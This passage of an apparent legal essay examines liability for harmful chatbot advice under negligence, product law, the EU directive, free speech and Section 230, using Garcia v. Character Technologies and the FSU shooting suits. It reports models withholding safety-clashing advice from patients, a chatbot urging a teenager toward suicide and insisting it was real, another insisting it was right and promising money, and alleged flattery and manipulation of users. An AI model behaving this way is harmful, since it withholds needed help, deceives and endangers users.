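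Scoring answers against a checklist of recommended steps gave a clearer result. In about 400 answers to eight of the pairs, the models covered 82.0% of the steps likely to clash with safety training if the person asking was a doctor, but only 68.9% if it was a patient. Coverage of the other steps was almost equal, at 72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients. If the models had simply been worse at answering patients, coverage should have dropped for both kinds of step.

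The size of the gap, and which model shows it, depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 measured a gap of 0.65 in its own answers, while Gemini 3 Flash measured 0.06 in the same answers and found most of the difference in Meta's Llama 4. With two other AI judges, the average gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The paired questions also differed in wording and some clinical details, as well as in who was asking. Gringras found no link between how much safety training a model had and the size of its gap, though five models are too few to rule one out.

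*Defensive AI* claims more than these results support. It describes the withholding as deterministic, attributes it to safety training, and compares the companies to Ford in the Pinto case. The experiment shows a tendency to withhold in difficult cases that Gringras designed to provoke it, and provides no evidence of what anyone at the companies knew.

The alprazolam answers are also a poor example of false reassurance, because every one told the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous, listed symptoms that needed emergency care, and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. Gringras's own model answer treats a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure. A jury could reasonably find that the chatbot had been careful.

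Causation is easier to prove under section 323 than under the ordinary test, but not as easy as Gringras makes it sound. He relies on *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let a case go to the jury on evidence that a hospital's carelessness had increased a patient's risk of death. The jury still had to decide whether the increased risk was a substantial factor in the death. Fuller answers also may not change what people do. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used language models did no better than a control group, although the models on their own identified 94.9% of the conditions.

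In the breakfast version, the man's claim would depend on how the reply affected him. Advice about food does not by itself encourage anyone to stay off a blood thinner. If the chatbot had added that he was "all set" for the appointment, he could say that it had assessed his preparations and failed to mention the dangerous one. The transcript would show what the chatbot said, and an expert could test whether the model would have warned of the danger if given the same facts in a dentist's words.

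## Defective products and liability without fault

The claims discussed so far require the man with the stroke to show that someone at the company was at fault. In a product claim, he must instead show that the chatbot was defective when it reached him and that the defect caused his stroke. If he does, the company must pay, whatever its staff knew and however careful they were.

American courts built this rule in stages. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a wheel that collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. He still had to prove negligence, and did so by showing that Buick had not tested the wheels it bought from a supplier. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court dropped that requirement for a man whose power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead. According to Open Casebook's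 *Products Liability*, the special rules for products matter most where ordinary tort law would leave the injured person without compensation.

The usual justification for liability without fault is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through the price, and that a customer can rarely find out what went wrong in the factory. The argument about evidence fits AI companies very well, but the argument about price is harder to apply because many chatbot users pay nothing.

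### Where carelessness comes back in

American law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. The manufacturer's care is completely irrelevant only in claims over manufacturing defects. The carmaker with the faulty brake line must pay because one car differed from the design, however many inspections that car passed.

A chatbot's rare bad answer differs from the bad brake line because every user gets the same model, and chance variation in the replies is part of how it works. If the chatbot gives safe advice in 199 conversations out of 200, the one bad answer is not what the company hoped for, but it still comes from the product as built. A court that treated the answer like the brake line would make companies pay for nearly every harmful error, which is probably why plaintiffs have concentrated on design.

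In a design case, the product is as its maker intended, so a court needs some other standard for calling it defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually compared with a safer design the maker could have used. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), and California lets plaintiffs use either test.

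Risk-utility balancing is very close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, so "liability without fault" seems a misleading name. Two differences can still help the man.

One is the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a California plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The company would have to justify its chatbot even if the tester's report were never disclosed.

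The other concerns dangers that nobody could have found. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), the Oregon Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would have sold the machine if it had known how dangerous the machine was. Under that approach, the jury assumes the manufacturer knew. If a chatbot fails only when the user mentions one particular dental insurer, reasonable testing might be unable to catch the problem. That is a good defense to a negligence claim, but it doesn't help the manufacturer under the *Phillips* test.

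Liability for failing to warn depends more explicitly on knowledge. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable, given the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference.

### The two design tests in the blood-thinner case

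The man would prefer the consumer-expectation test because he could argue it without an expert witness. The two sides would dispute whether people expect a chatbot to ask why a user takes a drug, and how the company had advertised the chatbot, much as they would under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

He may not get to use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases where jurors can judge a product's minimum safety from everyday experience. Jurors know that a car should not explode at a red light, but not how its frame should behave in an unusual collision. Many people now use chatbots daily, so jurors probably have some expectations of them, though perhaps not about how a model should handle missing medical facts.

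For the risk-utility test, his expert needs a specific alternative. Suppose she proposes a medication check that works in three steps:

1. A small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, detects any question about stopping, skipping or changing a prescribed drug.
2. The chatbot may not answer until the conversation contains the name of the drug and the reason for taking it. If either is missing, it asks.
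3. For a short list of drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, including blood thinners, it tells the user to keep taking the drug until he has spoken to the person who prescribed it, and explains why.

The expert can build this around the same model and repeat the tester's experiment. If the original chatbot told 30 of 200 simulated patients to stop, and the version with the check told 3, she has shown that a safer design would have worked. The check adds one message for users. It will sometimes interrupt a person who only wants to know whether to skip a vitamin, and the company can cite that as a drawback.

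| Claim | What the man must show | Where care or knowledge still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The answer departed from the intended design | Nowhere, but the claim fits a model badly |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | The chatbot was less safe than ordinary users expect | Hardly at all, though advertising affects what users expect |
| Design defect, risk-utility | The medication check, or something like it, was practical and worth having | In weighing costs and benefits, much as in negligence |
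| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a knowable danger, and he would have heeded one | In what experts could have known at the time |

A claim for failure to warn turns out to be nearly the same as the design claim here. The warning most likely to have saved him is one that appeared in the reply: people who take this drug for an irregular heartbeat can have a stroke if they stop. A chatbot that gave it would have answered the question properly. (Whether a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes is enough belongs with disclaimers.)

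Product liability generally leaves out pure economic loss, so the woman with the $9,000 tax penalty cannot use it. It may not apply to the dental clinic either. A shop that sells a defective car is strictly liable along with the manufacturer, but in *Hector v. Cedars-Sinai* (1986) a California appeal court refused to count a hospital as the seller of a defective pacemaker, because the hospital's main business was treating patients.

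### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

All of this assumes that the chatbot is a product and that bad advice can be a defect in one. The leading case against that assumption is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

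The judges ruled for Putnam on two grounds. On product liability, they held that the paper and print of a book may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. They feared that authors would stop writing if they had to pay for every injury that followed from their words, even when they had been careful. The plaintiffs offered to limit this liability to books of instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges thought that would not work because ideas so often come with proposals for action.

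On negligence, the judges decided that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. A publisher can take on such a duty, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine did when it tested products and gave them its seal. Putnam also did not have to print a warning that the book might be incomplete, since it could not have known what to warn about without checking the contents.

The Ninth Circuit made no exception for health advice. It cited cases that had rejected strict liability for a diet book whose reader died and for a nursing textbook whose reader tried its constipation remedy on herself.

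The plaintiffs' best argument was about aeronautical charts, which several courts had already treated as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for landing at Las Vegas showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings that seemed to use the same scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out the highest ground near the landing site. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable for a chart that accurately showed a landing procedure the government had got wrong.

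The Ninth Circuit distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide because it saw the charts as "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass. A defective compass can cause harm by physically injuring its user or by giving a wrong reading that leads them into danger. The court considered the guide more like a book about how to use a compass.

This distinction is not clear-cut. The missing hill in *Fluor* was a false picture of the world, as was the bad description of a mushroom, and someone foraging with a field guide is using it as a tool. The cases seem to differ more in how much judgment the user adds, and in how much free discussion would suffer if the maker had to pay. A pilot descending through cloud flies by the height on the chart, while a reader compares a description with a mushroom and decides for himself. Strict liability for books would threaten everyone who writes one, while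 for charts it threatens only a few specialist companies.

Chatbots have features of both. The reply "Yes, you can stop yours on Tuesday" leaves the man as little to interpret as a compass needle does, but the same model will also discuss the ethics of medicine with him. The judges in *Winter* made a remark that helps him, suggesting that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might resemble a compass. But the case was not about software, and a company could argue that its model was designed to produce a plausible reply and did so.

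The ruling on negligence is harder to apply to AI companies. Putnam published somebody else's book, while an AI company's own system writes the answer. The company can also check for errors with much less effort than a publisher can, by asking the model the same kind of question 200 times.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first prominent test of these ideas on a modern chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In her 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway set out the facts as the plaintiff alleged them.

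Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. The characters stutter, appear to type, and often insist that they are real people. Google later supplied the company with computing services, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehire both founders.

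Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. He talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who knew nothing about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he loved that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot's reply urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

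His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that the app was a service, not a product, and that its output was protected speech.

#### The rulings of May 2025

Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had objected to the content of the conversations, including the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide. She had also objected that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway relied partly on a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a pedestrian claimed that a driver had hit him because the Lyft app distracted her. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any message in it.

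Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but she declined to treat the language model's output as speech so early in the case. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model count as speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games without saying how the two were alike. The company could raise the argument again with better support.

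The judge also let the claims for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment continue. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law requires outrageous conduct, typically with physical contact, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell while his mother was not present. She did not dismiss it on the ground that a chatbot has no intentions.

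A plaintiff can combine a product claim with a claim that depends on knowledge, as Garcia did against Google. As the alleged maker of a component, Google could be liable regardless of what it knew if its technology was defective or if it had substantially helped to build that technology into a defective app. Merely publishing similar technology would not be enough. For aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The Florida court found both sets of allegations sufficient.

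Lawyers disagree about how much the *Garcia* ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places it in a wider trend, in which American courts look at how a platform functions instead of asking whether software in general is a product. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates what one trial judge can establish on a motion to dismiss. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. His caution seems right, since no jury ever decided whether the app was defective.

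#### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle after mediation, and they kept the terms private. The settlement means that the case will not go to trial and no appeal court will review Judge Conway's rulings in it. Other judges may follow her reasoning but are not bound by it.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, with debts that Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts at more than $50 million. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed its legal costs only partly and described its business as unsustainable even without them.

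The bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. An injured person whose claim is still open must file it in the bankruptcy, and will normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family that had settled but was still waiting for some of its money would be in the same position.

The bankruptcy may leave little money for injured users. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million, and Disney as the buyer of a licence and some other assets for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. The two sales would therefore bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, which is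 less than the reported debt. Liability insurance, if the company has any that applies, could matter more to injured users than the sale proceeds.

They probably cannot sue the buyer for injuries that happened before the sale. The court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a proposed sale of the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. Anyone the chatbot harms after the sale can still sue the new owner for what that owner does with the app. The judge will consider the sales at a hearing on December 7 and 8, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

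State governments are in a stronger position because the halt on lawsuits has an exception for officials who enforce public safety and consumer laws. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which a coalition of state attorneys general asked for conditions on any sale, including proper age checks and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. Kentucky was the only state that had sued by then.

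The bankruptcy halt does not normally protect other defendants either, so a claimant who can show that Google supplied a defective component could still sue Google, which has plenty of money. The part of Conway's order on component suppliers may therefore be worth more to other families than her ruling on the app itself.

### A wrong dose as a design defect or a false statement

Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it works well for a missing age check but is much harder to apply to advice. If a chatbot tells a mother to give her child 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5, she can accurately call the chatbot a badly designed dosing tool, and the company can just as accurately call the advice a false sentence.

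Conway observed that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If a judge took this literally, the exception for ideas would disappear, because every sentence a model produces is possible only because of the model's design. Under the company's version, a false statement could never be evidence of a defect, so hardly any chatbot that gives advice could be defective, because a chatbot's output consists of words.

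A more workable approach is to ask what change the plaintiff wants the company to make and whether a jury could approve it without objecting to an idea. Under this approach, it matters why the dose was wrong.

| Why the chatbot gave the wrong dose | Better description | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| It misplaces decimal points when it converts units | Bad design | A compass that points the wrong way |
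| It never asks how much the child weighs | Bad design | The confusing scales in *Aetna* |
| It accurately quotes a published textbook that is wrong | False content | *Winter*, although *Brocklesby* points the other way |
| It wrote the dose into a short story about a careless doctor | Expression | A novel |

The man's claim belongs in the second row because the medication check would apply to any question about stopping a drug and would not suppress any opinion about blood thinners. By contrast, a plaintiff who wanted the company to stop its chatbot from saying that doctors overprescribe blood thinners would be objecting to an idea, even if he called the change a "content safety feature".

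The case of the quoted textbook remains difficult. A developer that chose to have its model look up doses in an unreliable source has made a design decision, and *Brocklesby* suggests that repeating someone else's mistake is no defence for the maker of a tool. But search engines and libraries also repeat other people's mistakes. Liability might depend on whether the chatbot presented the dose as a quotation or as its own answer to the mother's question.

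Companies can avoid liability without fault for defective products if they persuade judges that a chatbot is a service, not a product, as OpenAI is trying to do in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

### The EU directive and the horseradish column

The European Union has settled by legislation that software is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring a revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that defined products as movable goods and electricity. The new definition includes software, and the preamble mentions AI systems by name. It applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or over the internet as a service. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

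The same passage of the preamble states that information is not a product. The rules therefore do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books, or the mere source code of software. A chatbot is software that produces information, so the American dispute over design and content continues under the directive in a different form.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

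The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. It must presume a defect if the company does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The company can rebut these presumptions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

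A manufacturer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time, although countries can restrict this defence. It would not help the company in the blood-thinner case, because one tester found the problem using 200 simulated patients. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not pure economic loss.

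The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot stays under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes it substantially. England left the EU before the reform, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive.

In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had printed a column about treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish, which told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman left it on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The court reasoned that the mistake concerned how to use horseradish, not the newspaper as a physical object. It regarded the advice as a service, which the 1985 product liability directive did not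 cover, but added that the woman might still have a claim under national rules such as those on fault.

An AI company will say that the man with the stroke is in the same position as the woman with the horseradish, because his chatbot worked as software and the mistake was about a drug. He will reply that a newspaper carries any column its editors put in it, whereas the chatbot composed the answer itself. He will argue that because the chatbot is designed to answer questions, a fault in how it answers is a fault in the product.

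His argument seems stronger if he complains about the missing question, which concerns how the software behaves. If he complains only that one sentence was untrue, his argument is weaker because the preamble's remark about information applies almost directly. The EU court has not yet had to rule on this.

### The Hangzhou Internet Court

A Chinese court has taken the opposite view on whether a chatbot is a product. According to Chinese press reports from January 2026, a man asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against him.

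According to the reports, the judges treated generative AI as a service and applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code. They reasoned that such a service has no fixed purpose to check its quality against, that its provider cannot fully foresee or control the output, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. The company had to take reasonable steps to make its answers accurate and to warn users about errors, but it did not have to guarantee every answer, and the judges thought it had met this duty. They also found that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for the company, and that the man had not proved any actual loss.

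The man had no injury of the kind that product liability compensates, so the case is a weak guide to what would happen after a stroke. His claim would probably have failed in California or Austria too. The judges' first reason is also less convincing for a chatbot that a company sells specifically to answer questions about medication, because it has a fixed purpose and a tester can inspect it.

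## Advice used to commit a crime, and the free speech defence

In most of the cases so far, the person who followed the advice was the one hurt. Suppose instead that the man with the blood thinner never uses the chatbot. His nephew, who expects to inherit his house, asks it whether an uncle with an irregular heartbeat would be in danger if he missed his pills for a week. The chatbot correctly answers that the uncle could have a stroke. The nephew hides the pills, and his uncle has a stroke.

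The reply is nearly the same as the warning that would have saved the man in the original case. If the company had to pay whenever it could foresee someone misusing such a warning, it would have a reason to stop giving the warning to anyone. Courts have mostly avoided that result by asking what the helper knew or wanted.

Intent matters both to liability for helping with another person's crime, which generally requires knowledge or purpose, and to the free speech defence. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment bars most negligence claims unless the plaintiff meets the demanding test for incitement, which requires intent.

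### What a helper must know or want

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), California prosecutors charged a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that several of his customers were prostitutes. An appeal court held that this knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy, at least when the crime was a minor one. Prosecutors also needed evidence that he wanted the crime to succeed, such as inflated prices for those customers or a service with no lawful use. The court thought knowledge alone might be enough for very serious crimes. The *Model Penal Code* sets a stricter test for accomplices, who must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence.

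Civil courts also hold people liable for aiding and abetting, and the leading recent case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that makes anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack liable. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that the companies' software recommended its posts.

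The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding means taking part in a wrong consciously and culpably. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and the relatives mainly accused them of failing to remove it. Nothing tied the companies closely to this attack. Under the opinion, courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who helped only a little must have had a guiltier state of mind to be liable.

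A chatbot company can use most of this reasoning, because it too offers one service to everybody. The comparison is weaker on assistance, since Thomas described the recommendation software as indifferent to the content it passed on, whereas a chatbot composes an answer to the nephew's exact question. The chatbot's help is therefore more substantial, but the company still lacks the necessary knowledge if nobody there has read the conversation.

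### *Rice v. Paladin*

In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued Paladin, the publisher of a manual for contract killers, for aiding and abetting. A man had hired a killer to murder his former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son, hoping to inherit the boy's medical settlement. The killer followed the manual and also murdered the boy's nurse. Paladin did not dispute that it knew criminals would use the manual.

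Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the manual and had assisted the one in this case, because it wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its purpose. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but a federal appeals court reversed and sent the case towards trial. It held that a publisher who intentionally helps someone commit murder does not gain a constitutional defence just because the help takes the form of words. The parties later settled.

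The same judges warned that the First Amendment might, in some contexts, prevent liability based only on foreseeing or knowing that others could misuse information. Paladin's admission of intent therefore decided the appeal. AI companies are unlikely to make such an admission, but the judges added that a jury could have inferred intent without it, from the manual's stated purpose, its marketing and its lack of any obvious lawful use.

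Little of that evidence would exist against the maker of a general chatbot, because the chatbot has many lawful uses and the maker normally forbids helping with violence. But a company that advertised a model to fraudsters as a tool for writing convincing scams would be in much the same position as Paladin.

### The free speech argument

The constitutional defence has three steps:

1. A chatbot's output is speech, or at least something that its users have a right to receive.
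2. If companies must pay for careless speech, they will suppress useful speech as well.
3. Plaintiffs should therefore have to prove intent.

The last step usually relies on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

#### Speakers and listeners

The defendants in *Garcia*, where the judge left the speech question open, relied heavily on listeners' rights. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Character Technologies' argument that liability would violate the rights of "millions of C.AI users". The free speech group FIRE supported the company in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information.

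In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an online civil liberties group, fears that if chatbot output has no free speech protection, a government could decide which political views chatbots may express. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, replies that the output does not convey any person's thoughts and is "purely a process of statistical correlation".

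Bergman's reply does not really answer Branum. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad without deciding what rights its foreign authors had. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the governor would harm readers in the same way, by limiting what they can read, whether or not a model has views to express.

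Chatbot output may not all deserve the same protection, even if it is speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law that output can be speech and still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. The man with the stroke had an interest in receiving a correct answer about his pills, not a false one, and liability for carelessness may serve that interest.

#### The chilling effect

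The law professor Eugene Volokh defends the second step with the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticises teenage suicide. He does not think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was unreasonable, or that authors should have to worry about the harmful behaviour of a tiny fraction of their audience.

His argument is convincing for plays because every reader gets the same text. Shakespeare could protect a few vulnerable teenagers only by changing the play for everyone. But a chatbot can answer a worried niece who asks about missed pills and refuse the nephew if he has just written that he wants his uncle dead. A duty to take into account what a user has revealed would not stop it from answering the niece.

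The duty would still affect some harmless users, because people write crime novels, make bad jokes and express anger they will never act on, and a cautious company would refuse some of them. But the chilling effect depends on how much the user has to reveal before the company must react. It would be severe if a neutral question were enough, and much smaller if the duty applied only after the user announced a plan.

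#### From chilling to intent

The third step is the weakest, because the law already accepts some risk of chilling speech. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to make publishers liable for negligently defaming private citizens. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its free speech defence.

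In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a magazine had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement, and the man who placed it later took part in a contract killing. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the negligence award to the victim's sons. It held that a magazine need not investigate its advertisements, but can be liable if the danger is clear from the advertisement itself. Advertisements get less constitutional protection than books, so the decision does not settle what standard applies to a chatbot.

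The incitement test is also poorly suited to ordinary bad advice. Stopping a blood thinner is not a crime, so the man could never prove that the chatbot had incited lawless action, even if the company had known that the answer was likely to kill him. A judge who applied *Brandenburg* to his case would be eliminating the claim, not just raising the standard of proof.

A court that worried about chilling speech could require recklessness, as the Supreme Court did for threats in *Counterman*. That would protect a company whose chatbot made a rare, unexpected mistake, but not a company that ignored the tester's report. Requiring purpose would bring back the immunity argument.

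### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives companies another defence. Under it, a website or similar service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts on Facebook that patients should stop their blood thinners, a reader harmed by following the advice generally has to sue the poster, not Facebook.

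Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose model composes a reply seems to meet that definition. The user supplies the question and millions of people supplied the training text, but none of them wrote the answer. When Bloomberg Law surveyed the teen chatbot cases in October 2025, no defendant had yet invoked Section 230.

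Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that liability depends on technical design. They note that a model can produce harmful text that appears nowhere in its training data. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT falsely reported that Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had misappropriated trade secrets, perhaps because he had written academic articles about them. It would be hard to name another content provider who supplied that accusation.

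They analyse Section 230 separately for models that compose freely, systems that only quote, systems that look up documents before answering, and models that developers have tuned on human ratings. In the blood-thinner case, a chatbot that copied one sentence from a hospital's website would resemble a search engine and have a good claim to immunity. Its claim would be weaker if it rewrote the page and dropped the word "not". A chatbot that said yes because the company had rewarded agreement would have the weakest claim, because the company helped create the fault.

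Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and ask judges to think about which designs their rulings will encourage. If Section 230 protected only quotation, for example, a company might have its model quote a web page's mistake word for word, even when the model could have corrected it.

Requiring intent creates a similar problem. Henderson and colleagues argue that AI does not act "consciously or with purpose", so a court would have to look for intent among the people who built and ran the system. If a company pays staff to review alarming conversations, those employees may learn about a crime before it happens. A rule based on knowledge therefore favours a less careful company that reviews nothing, unless judges treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the Supreme Court did in *Global-Tech*. A negligence standard avoids this problem because failing to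 review conversations can itself be careless.

### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. Several lawsuits now allege that he had talked to ChatGPT about violence for months and that it gave him information he used in the attack.

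Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Two injured bystanders, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, filed separate suits on the same day in July. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

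Joshi's complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for negligence and defective design, neither of which requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. It also alleges that ChatGPT was "co-conspiring" in some of the conversations and that it failed to "connect the dots". These descriptions conflict, because conspirators agree on a plan, and ChatGPT could not have agreed to a plan it never recognised. The failure to recognise the plan is the better basis for her case. It resembles the missing question in the blood-thinner case, since in both the complaint is that the chatbot answered without taking account of the person asking.

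#### Knowledge of the plan

Law360 reported that OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. But Joshi said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that "OpenAI knew this would happen."

Joshi's complaint alleges that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that GPT-4o flattered and manipulated users. If true, this would show that the company knew of a general danger, but not that it knew about this man. Knowledge of a general danger can support a claim of negligence and perhaps recklessness, but aiding a crime normally requires knowledge of the crime itself.

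*Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of its safeguards. The company said that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who may contact the police about an imminent threat. This shows that OpenAI considered such a system practical. But the description comes from the blog post that OpenAI published when the Raines sued, four months after the shooting, so Mall still has to find out what system existed in April 2025.

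Defenders of OpenAI say that the gunman's questions would not have stood out. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that most people who contemplate suicide never attack anyone, and that a person who fears school shootings might ask what would happen after one. This is right about each question on its own, but Joshi claims that the whole series would have alarmed "any thinking human".

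A better system could have staff review the conversations that a filter flags. To use invented numbers, suppose a million people a month ask ChatGPT about guns or past attacks, and ten of them are planning violence. The filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Reporting everyone it flags to the police would be terrible, because it would mean reporting roughly 1,100 innocent people for each real planner. But having staff spend five minutes on each flagged conversation would take only about 830 hours a month, which a large company can afford.

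#### Duty to strangers

OpenAI's other argument in September was that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Florida law gives both sides something to cite. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court refused to make a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a man whom his patient later killed, partly because violence is so hard to predict. If a psychiatrist who knows his patient has no such duty, OpenAI can say, a chatbot company should not have one either. (Florida has since changed its rules for therapists by statute.)

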